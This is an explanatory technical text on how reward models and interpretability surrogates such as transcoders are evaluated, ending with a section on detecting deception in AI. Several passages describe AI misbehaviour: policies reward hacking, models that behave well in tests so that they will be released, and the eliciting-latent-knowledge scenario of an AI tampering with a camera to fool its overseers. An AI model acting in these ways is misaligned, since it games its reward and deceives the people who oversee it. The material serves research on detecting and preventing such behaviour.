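Starting from a language model does not settle how a reward model will generalize. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds that can share the same language model, comparisons and Bradley–Terry training. An explicit reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's final hidden state after it has processed the prompt and the answer. An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the answer:

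r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π₀ is the language model before training on the comparisons, π is the same model afterward, and β is a constant. If training has doubled an answer's probability, the score is about 0.69β.

In their simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four preferred answers that expressed agreement and four rejected answers that expressed disagreement, then trained both kinds of reward model using four small language models. Both kinds were 100% accurate on these answers, even with new prompts. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were about 2% accurate. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit reward models almost always scored the paraphrased disagreement higher than the paraphrased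 agreement.

This happens because they compute the score differently. Training an implicit reward model makes the words of the preferred answers more probable. Probabilities have to add up to one, so other words that would fit there, including synonyms, become less probable. Training can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of a preferred answer.

An explicit score depends on the answer only through its hidden state. If the hidden states stay fixed, a training step changes the score of a new answer in proportion to an inner product, as in the networks that Dolgova and colleagues analyzed. Here the inner product is between the new answer's hidden state and the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose those two hidden states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those of the answers' paraphrases are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The difference is (2, 0),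 and its inner products with the paraphrases' hidden states are 1.6 and −1.6. Training on the original pair therefore also raises the score of the preferred answer's paraphrase and lowers the score of the rejected answer's paraphrase.

Some researchers had suggested another explanation, that implicit reward models have a harder task because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward models recognized correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit ones, but produced no correct routes themselves. So they could recognize good answers without learning to write them.

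Larger experiments used six language models with up to eight billion parameters and gave these average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
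| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on math, the explicit and implicit reward models were equally accurate on new pairs from the same source. On math from another source, the explicit models were nearly perfect and the implicit ones were close to chance. More test pairs from the original source would not have revealed this difference, but the analysis of how each kind of model computes its score predicted it.

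The prediction applies only to changes in wording. When the training data came from general chat, the implicit reward models did better on math and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Knowing one difference in mechanism was enough to predict one kind of failure, but not to determine which kind of reward model is better overall.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor guide for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced this to low reward variance, which means that the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy currently tends to write.

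Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one bad, one fair and one good. The policy writes the fair and good answers about half the time each and almost never writes the bad one. An accurate reward model scores the bad, fair and good answers 0, 0.99 and 1. An inaccurate one scores them 0.5, 0 and 1, so it ranks the bad answer above the fair one and gets only two of the three pairs right. But the policy has to learn to write the good answer rather than the fair one, and their scores differ by 0.01 in the accurate model and by 1 in the inaccurate one. The reward variance is therefore about 0.000025 with the accurate model and 0.25 with the inaccurate one. RLHF usually uses policy gradient methods, which in this case change the policy in proportion to the difference in scores, so the policy would start to improve 100 times as fast with the inaccurate model.

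Razin and colleagues proved that, other things being equal, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. If a policy mostly wrote the bad and fair answers, training with the accurate reward model would quickly lead it to avoid the bad one, while training with the inaccurate reward model would lead it to favor the bad one over the fair one. Best-of-N sampling with the accurate reward model always picks the best answer available, however small the differences between the scores.

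To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward. They shrank the differences between that model's scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111. Five other reward models correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers, but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect models worked better than training with the true reward.

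Accuracy still mattered. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy learned to produce answers that scored well without being good, which is called reward hacking. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance alone and 0.94 with variance and accuracy combined. These figures are rough because they come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to make the policy learn slowly.

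Two reward models can rank every answer in the same order and still give different scores, just as the clock and pizza networks gave the same answers with different scores. An evaluator can find this difference by recording the scores on the policy's own answers, without examining the models' internals.

### Accuracy benchmarks

Most audits of reward models measure preference accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for example, has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, math and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one correct answer higher than three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Most of the prompts come from real conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Another part uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and checks that the reward model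 doesn't strongly favor one correct answer over the others.

Malik and colleagues checked whether benchmark scores predicted how well reward models worked in practice. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-N sampling with 16 answers per prompt. In RLHF with 17 reward models, the benchmark helped identify the weak ones, but decent and good reward models produced similar policies. Some of the highest scorers barely improved the policy because they had started from a different language model than the policy had. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF results.

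Best-of-N sampling is easier to predict, probably because it chooses among answers that the existing policy already writes. RLHF changes the policy and can lead it to answers unlike any in the benchmark, as with the spinning arm. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and their results in RLHF.

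Researchers have since tried to make benchmarks more predictive. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm in training and a few help. Measures that account for this usually predicted RLHF results better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark predicts results better than other benchmarks do, for both best-of-N sampling and RLHF. Better correlations make these benchmarks more useful for choosing a reward model, but the benchmarks test only behavior and do not show why a model gives the scores it does.

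### Written reasons

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, so an evaluator can check the reasons as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of someone upset about a presentation that went badly. One reply is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A reward model correctly chooses the first reply but gives the bulleted list as its reason.

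Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Training the same policy with each model steadily raised the policy's scores. But on other tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. On the three benchmarks, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

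Across the reward models used for training, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy. The share of cases with both a correct choice and a matching reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Training for correct choices alone could also make the reasons worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on one benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct choices with mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%.

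The correlations are impressive, but they come from a small number of related reward models. Gemini 3 Pro, another AI model, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched, so a valid reason missing from its explanations could count as a mismatch. A written reason is also an output and, like Mythos 5's justifications for its attacks, may not describe what produced the choice. Checking reasons therefore tests behavior in more detail but does not test mechanism.

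*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that accuracy no longer clearly separates the strongest models from the others, while the consistency of their reasons still does. The paper calls a correct choice made for the wrong reason "deceptive alignment", which is misleading because the term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A reward model can favor bulleted lists without having any such goal.

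### Edits to answers

Another way to find out what affects a score is to change the answer and score it again. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. An explanation names a specific behavior, such as giving a concrete example. To check it, the researchers have a language model add the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

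They applied this to three reward models. For one, the explanations from their best explainer passed both checks 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an earlier method. The best figures for the other two were 41% and 45%, so even the best explainers' explanations failed at least one check more than half the time.

Unlike accuracy benchmarks, these edits provide causal evidence. If adding a bulleted list raises the score and removing it lowers the score, the list probably matters. But an edit can also change other things, such as the answer's length or clarity. This is still a behavioral test, because the researchers change the reward model's input and not its internal states. The test is nonetheless useful for removing biases. For example, He and colleagues added suspected biases to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers below the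 preferred ones, which reduced reward hacking on separate benchmarks.

### Internal features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to testing mechanism. The researchers began with behavior, looking for changes to the text that reverse a reward model's ranking without changing which answer is better. For example, they took two answers about the Declaration of Independence and added a warning to the correct one that it might be misleading, and a statement to the incorrect one that it was helpful and safe. The reward model then scored the incorrect answer higher. They also used paraphrases and secret trigger words planted during training.

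They then examined the reward model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A probe, in this case a small classifier, could use these features to detect pairs whose ranking had been reversed, but its success alone does not show that the reward model uses the features.

The researchers then found the features that were much more active on the altered answers than on the originals, suppressed them inside the reward model, and recomputed the scores. This substantially reduced the number of wrong rankings while largely preserving performance on ordinary answers, which is good evidence that the features help cause the reversals. They also trained a second method that uses all the features to correct the scores. That method can be useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence about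 mechanism because it could work even if the features only indicate that someone has altered the answer.

The intervention explains part of one kind of error. It does not show how the reward model computes its ordinary scores, or whether it ranks ordinary pairs correctly for the right reasons. An audit of an ordinary reward model also cannot show how many biases it has missed, since nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can get around this by planting biases in a model and checking whether auditors can find them without being told what they are.

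## Simpler models used as explanations

When a model is too complicated to follow, auditors often study a simpler one in its place. This surrogate might be a few rules fitted to a bank's loan decisions, or a network of readable parts that stands in for one layer of a language model. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the original model's, and its mechanistic faithfulness is how closely its computational steps match.

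Fidelity is a kind of average agreement between a surrogate and the model it explains, so anyone who can run both can estimate it from a sample of inputs. Establishing mechanistic faithfulness requires evidence about the steps the models use to compute their outputs. The two are easy to confuse because researchers sometimes call a surrogate "faithful" when they have measured only its fidelity.

### Income and postcode

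Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who earns at least £40,000 and uses no other information. In one month the bank has 1,000 applicants, half from a postcode in the north of a city and half from one in the south:

| | Earns at least £40,000 | Earns less |
|---|---|---|
| North | 475 | 25 |
| South | 25 | 475 |

A surrogate approves everyone from the north and rejects everyone from the south. It agrees with the bank's model on 475 approvals and 475 rejections, so its fidelity is 95%.

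An auditor wants to know whether the bank treats people differently because of where they live. The two rules lead to different decisions only for the 25 low earners in the north and the 25 high earners in the south, and the surrogate is wrong about all 50. It rejects the high earners from the south, all of whom the bank approved, so the auditor might wrongly accuse the bank of discrimination. If the bank's model had used postcode and the surrogate had used income, fidelity would also have been 95%, and the auditor might have cleared a discriminatory model.

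Higher fidelity would not have solved the problem. If those 50 people had applied in a different month, the surrogate would have had 100% fidelity and still used a different rule. Fidelity also depends on who applies. If better-paid people moved to the south and 300 of the 500 applicants there earned at least £40,000, the two models would agree on only 67.5% of applicants.

An auditor who can run the bank's model can test whether it uses postcode by changing the postcode on an application but not the income. The surrogate's decision changes, but the bank's does not.

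### Explanations that use different features

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using surrogates to justify decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment. One of her arguments is that an explanation can't have perfect fidelity, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case in ten. Since users can't be certain which explanations are correct, she concludes that they can't trust the surrogate or the original model.

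This argument conflates matching outputs with matching steps. A surrogate could reproduce every output by different steps, just as merge sort and insertion sort produce the same sorted list. People could then use the surrogate instead of the original, as Rudin says, but it would not explain how the original works. Her other argument is that even a surrogate that performs almost identically to the original may use completely different features. This is stronger because it doesn't depend on imperfect fidelity.

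Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores using race, age and criminal history. Race still mattered in the linear model after accounting for the other two, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

Rudin points out that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and that it may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. A linear surrogate can give weight to race even if the original model does not use it. Suppose scores fall steeply between the ages of 18 and 25 and hardly at all after that. A straight line fitted to these scores will underestimate those of the youngest defendants. If one racial group includes more very young defendants, the surrogate can reduce its errors by using race.

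This shows that ProPublica's inference was unsound, but it doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because the company keeps the model secret. Unequal scores may also be unfair whatever features produce them, and critics can argue this without making any claim about the model's mechanism.

Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and using models that people can understand in the first place. A three-rule model based only on age and number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. This is a good solution where simple models work well, as they often do on structured data such as criminal records. But no three-rule model can translate a novel or write a program, so researchers still need other ways to understand language models.

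Even a correct account of a model is not an account of what the model makes predictions about. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Maps of the image regions that influenced the networks highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps were accurate about the networks. But the markers predicted the infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

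More data from new hospitals exposed that shortcut, but would not expose one that holds at every hospital available for testing. Oh and Jin add that even a model that predicts perfectly may be organized quite differently from what it predicts. If so, a perfect explanation of the model would describe the wrong mechanism for the disease.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers who study a network's internals often make a simplified version of the network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such versions still match the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". There were 20 types of bracket,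 and the training sequences were nested at most ten deep.

The transformers seemed to learn a two-step method. The first layer computed the nesting depth of each position. An attention head in the second layer used this depth to find the correct opening bracket, by comparing a list of numbers computed at the current position (the query) with a list computed at each earlier position (the key).

Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on new sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Replacing each list with the closest of a limited number of typical ones had a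 similar effect.

This probably happened because the simplified lists kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was enough for familiar sequences. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original could generalize.

Another simplification had the opposite effect. The researchers made the head attend only to the best match instead of spreading its attention over several positions. This version matched the original well on new arrangements, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on sequences nested more than ten deep, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those sequences. A surrogate that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input may not match it on another.

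Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in somewhat larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. The transformers were trained on Java functions, and their simplified versions agreed with them more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which appeared to be an induction head, reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because programmers' code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

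The researchers used small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data would close some of the gaps. Others might remain, because a method that keeps only the largest variation in a network's activations would discard a feature that accounts for little of that variation, even if the feature is important for unfamiliar inputs.

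### Transcoders

Friedman and colleagues simplified attention heads, but transformers also have multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layers that process each position separately. MLPs are often hard to interpret because a unit may respond to several unrelated concepts, and a concept may involve many units.

A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP layer. It has many more units than the layer it replaces, but only a few are active at a time, and researchers hope that each of these units, called features, will have one recognizable meaning. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations:

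z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

T(x) = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the input to the MLP layer, z lists how active each feature is, and T(x) is the transcoder's output. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimize

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the squared difference between the two outputs. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages activity, and λ sets its weight.

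A sparse autoencoder is similar in form to a transcoder, but it reproduces its own input, so it describes what a set of activations contains. A transcoder replaces a step of computation, which makes it useful for tracing how one feature affects another. In a transcoder, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a number that is the same for every input. In the original MLP, the effect of one feature on another can change with the rest of the input.

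Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. To measure fidelity, they replaced an MLP layer with its transcoder and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They also examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. They found that 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's were each activated by text with a clear pattern. One feature they examined in another model responded to pieces of surnames, mostly Polish ones, such as "kowski".

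Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term of the training objective the "faithfulness loss", but it measures fidelity, which is how closely the transcoder's output matches the MLP's. Nothing in the objective requires the transcoder to use the same steps as the MLP. Readable features are no evidence that it does, since a surrogate can be easy to understand because it works more simply than the original.

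### A feature the original lacks

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a very simple case of a transcoder with the wrong mechanism. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. For each number xᵢ, it computes

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

If xᵢ is 0.4, the first unit returns 0.4 and the second returns zero. If xᵢ is −0.4, the first returns zero and the second returns 0.4. The original handles each number separately.

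Olah first trained a transcoder on random lists in which some numbers lay between −1 and 1 and the others were zero. It learned almost exactly the same units. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b),

where λ and b are constants (this λ is not the weight of the sparsity penalty).

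For example, let λ be 1 and b be 2. On p, the sum is 3, so the ReLU returns 1 and the feature outputs all of p at once. On a list with a single 1, the sum is 1 and the feature stays off. The original has no unit that detects p, so the transcoder memorized something the original did not.

The sparsity penalty explains why. The original's method needs three active units for p, while the memorizing feature needs only one. When p is common enough, learning a special feature for it reduces the penalty without making the output less accurate. Olah found that the feature depended on both repetition and the penalty, and that increasing either made memorization more likely.

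The two mechanisms agree on p but respond differently to small changes in it. If the second number rises to 1.1, the original returns 1, 1.1 and 1 for the first three numbers. The memorizing feature's sum becomes 3.1, so by itself it returns 1.1 for all three. In the original, each output depends only on its own input, but near p the memorizing feature makes each output depend on all three inputs.

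To fix this, Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's. A layer's Jacobian is the table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. Comparing whole tables would take a lot of computation for a large model, so the method compares the effects of small changes in random directions. In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorizing feature, although the features for the three repeated numbers still differed slightly from the original's.

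Matching derivatives is only a partial solution. A transcoder can satisfy the new penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which affect the derivatives a lot but add very little to the sparsity penalty. An exact match may also be undesirable. If a network stores many concepts in overlapping groups of units, its derivatives include side effects of the overlap that a good explanation should leave out. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and says models probably do memorize some data, in which case a memorizing feature would be correct.

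### A two-step circuit and a one-step surrogate

A cross-layer transcoder covers all of a model's MLP layers together. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used this design to study an 18-layer transformer and Claude Haiku 3.5. In ordinary transcoders, the same concept often activates a similar feature in layer after layer, producing a long, repetitive chain. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

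When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the smaller model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. All the test prompts were ones the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, they added the replacement model's errors back in and kept the original's attention patterns fixed. The corrected model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because the corrections would produce it whatever the features were.

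*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested the design on a network whose mechanism the researchers had written by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. Its first layer has four units:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are zero. The units g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer then computes

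i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 if both pairs differ and zero if not.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but it replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table, using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the features each recognized one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer at the same time. The other four recognized inputs for which at least one XOR is false.

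An intervention distinguishes the two models. Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false, so that e, g and i are all 1. If we set e to 0 after the first layer, the original's second layer computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1), so i becomes 0. In the surrogate, i stays at 1 because a first-layer feature has already computed it directly from a, b, c and d.

The sparsity penalty favors the lookup table because an already active feature can write to another layer with little increase in the penalty. The penalty depends on how active a feature is and on the combined length of its output weights. Suppose writing to one layer takes weights of length 1. A single feature that writes to two layers has weights of combined length √2, or about 1.41, while two features that each write to one layer have a total length of 2. For ten layers, the figures are about 3.2 and 10. The penalty also includes a function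 that levels off at high values, so extra outputs increase it even less.

Any two-step account needs at least one active feature in each layer when the answer is true, while the lookup table needs only one in total. Ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, do not get this reduction. In the same experiment, they also matched every output, and their second-layer features took e, f, g and h as inputs, as in the original.

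The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, they traced which features contributed to the model's top prediction on several dozen prompts. Nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer transcoder came from the first two layers, whereas those in the ordinary transcoders built up steadily across the layers.

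This evidence is weak by itself. Cross-layer transcoders are supposed to merge repeated features into early layers, so even a mechanistically faithful one would use early layers more. The two transcoders for Gemma also came from different developers, so differences in training might account for some of the contrast.

Gemma has memorized the MIT License, a standard software license, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the ordinary transcoders, one group of features promoted forms of "sell" and another promoted present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Some features in the second group were also active in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 prompts without them. Suppressing them in the model changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect with an invented license. The researchers could not find a counterpart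 to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose features suggested that the model was only looking up the memorized text.

The interventions are good evidence that the verb features affect Gemma's prediction, so the cross-layer account seems to omit something real. They don't show that the rest of the ordinary transcoders' account is right, because nobody knows the true mechanism and those transcoders may have added steps that Gemma does not use. The toy network also had only 16 inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy. A table for every sentence a language model can process would be impossibly large, although shortcuts for common phrases would not be.

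### Planning a rhyme

Interventions test mechanism better than matching outputs does, but two models can also respond similarly to an intervention for different reasons. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at different positions in the text. The model's final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

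Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the same kind of intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using open cross-layer transcoders. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the graph again had a single spike, but it was at the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, or in one case one token earlier. An intervention there can make a word more likely to come next without changing any plan, so the spike is not evidence of one. In two of the seven combinations, the effect was large enough to change the text noticeably. Random features also tended to have their largest effect at the end of the prompt, though it was much smaller.

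Jacopin then had the models write a whole line after an intervention at the line break. In one version with Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. The rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the added word "around" but still rhymes with the earlier "about".

In another test, which did not use a transcoder, Jacopin took two poems identical except for the last word of the third line and copied Gemma's entire internal state at the line break from one poem to the other. If that state contained a plan for the next rhyme, the rhyme should have changed. It changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

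Jacopin concludes that the experiments reproduced the shape of the original curve but not its mechanism. This does not refute the finding about Claude Haiku 3.5, a far larger model, and Hanna and Ameisen found in 2026 that planning becomes stronger as models grow. Anthropic's method for finding features was also not available for these transcoders, so Jacopin had to find them by looking at which words they promote. Such features are likely to act on the next word, so most of the tests would have missed a plan represented in some other form. Copying the whole state avoids that problem, but only one model rhymed reliably enough for that test.

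### Circuits from weight-sparse models

A different approach is to train the original model to be simple enough to study directly. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers with nearly all weights set to zero. They removed as much of the model as they could without losing performance on a narrow task, and treated the remaining circuit as an explanation. These circuits were smaller and easier to interpret than those from ordinary models.

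A later replication broadly confirmed these results but found that the circuits often worked differently from the full models. One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the full model, an attention head attended to the name. In the circuit, the same head gave equal weight to every earlier word. The circuit still succeeded because the removal process had kept only parts that responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

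Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. On all of these, a model can get the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These two rules differ on "when Leo was at the store, Peter urged", where the first gives "him" and the second gives "her". On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. But many of the 77 circuits that performed well in the search almost always chose the wrong pronoun on these sentences.

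The removal process could even produce a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the researcher asked for "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit with about 30 parts was right more than 95% of the time, while the same task with "he" and "she" needed about 10 parts for a similar result. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but good performance by a small circuit is still weak evidence that the full model used it. These results count against this way of finding circuits, but they don't settle whether models with sparse weights are easier to understand by other methods.

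### Checks against the original model

Transcoders have to match the original model after every layer, not just in its final output. Olah points out that this leaves much less room for a different mechanism. For example, a surrogate that had to reproduce the half-finished list after every step of insertion sort could hardly be using merge sort. Ameisen and colleagues hope that matching each layer on a wide range of text will keep the mechanisms similar, but they do not consider this guaranteed.

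This is a good reason to expect fewer errors from a transcoder than from a surrogate like the one for the loan model. But the transcoder in Olah's example had to match only one layer and still learned the wrong mechanism within that layer. The cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network matched both layers exactly, but it got the mechanism wrong by computing the second layer's output directly from the first layer's input, which its design allows. So it matters which information each step of a surrogate can use, as well as which outputs it has to match.

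Researchers can test an explanation drawn from a surrogate model by intervening on the original model, as they do when they check for causal abstraction. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The surrogate suggested that the model first identified Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added California features, it answered "Sacramento".

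Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this check is partly independent of the transcoder because, although it uses the transcoder's features, the answer comes from the original model. If the transcoder had badly misrepresented the original model's computation, the predicted answer would probably not have appeared. The independence is only partial because the researchers tested only steps they had identified with the transcoder, and described them in terms of its features.

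Some newer methods have no such check built in. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English, a second network tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and representing a decision to soften bad news. If the mention of "sorry" is enough to reconstruct the activation, the claim about a decision could be false without making the reconstruction less accurate. The method's developers recommend confirming its descriptions by other means, such as interventions.

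Ameisen and colleagues measured how well interventions on the original model agree with the surrogate's predictions. They ranked pairs of features by how strongly the first should influence the second according to the surrogate, then removed the first feature from the original and recorded the effect on the second. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original and the corrected surrogate. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

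Their tests of particular explanations were coarser. They usually changed several related features at once, tried the change at different layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for a general claim, such as that Claude Haiku 3.5 identifies Texas as a step towards answering "Austin", than for the individual connections in the surrogate's account of how it does so.

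## Detecting deception

Researchers also read a model's internals to find out whether it is deceiving someone, a narrower question than how it computes its outputs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. By this definition, a model that is simply mistaken does not deceive, and neither does one that knowingly says something false without trying to mislead anyone. A reliable detector would be most valuable against a model that behaves well in tests so that its developers will release it, because its test behavior would look like an honest model's.

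To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The labels may be wrong, because an output that looks deceptive can have another cause. Even if the labels are right, a detector may match them by responding to some other difference between the deceptive and honest examples.

### Two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show how a system can match every label without being honest. An AI guards a diamond by operating a vault's complicated machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses the video so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond looks safe. But some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still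 look fine.

To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in situations people can't check.

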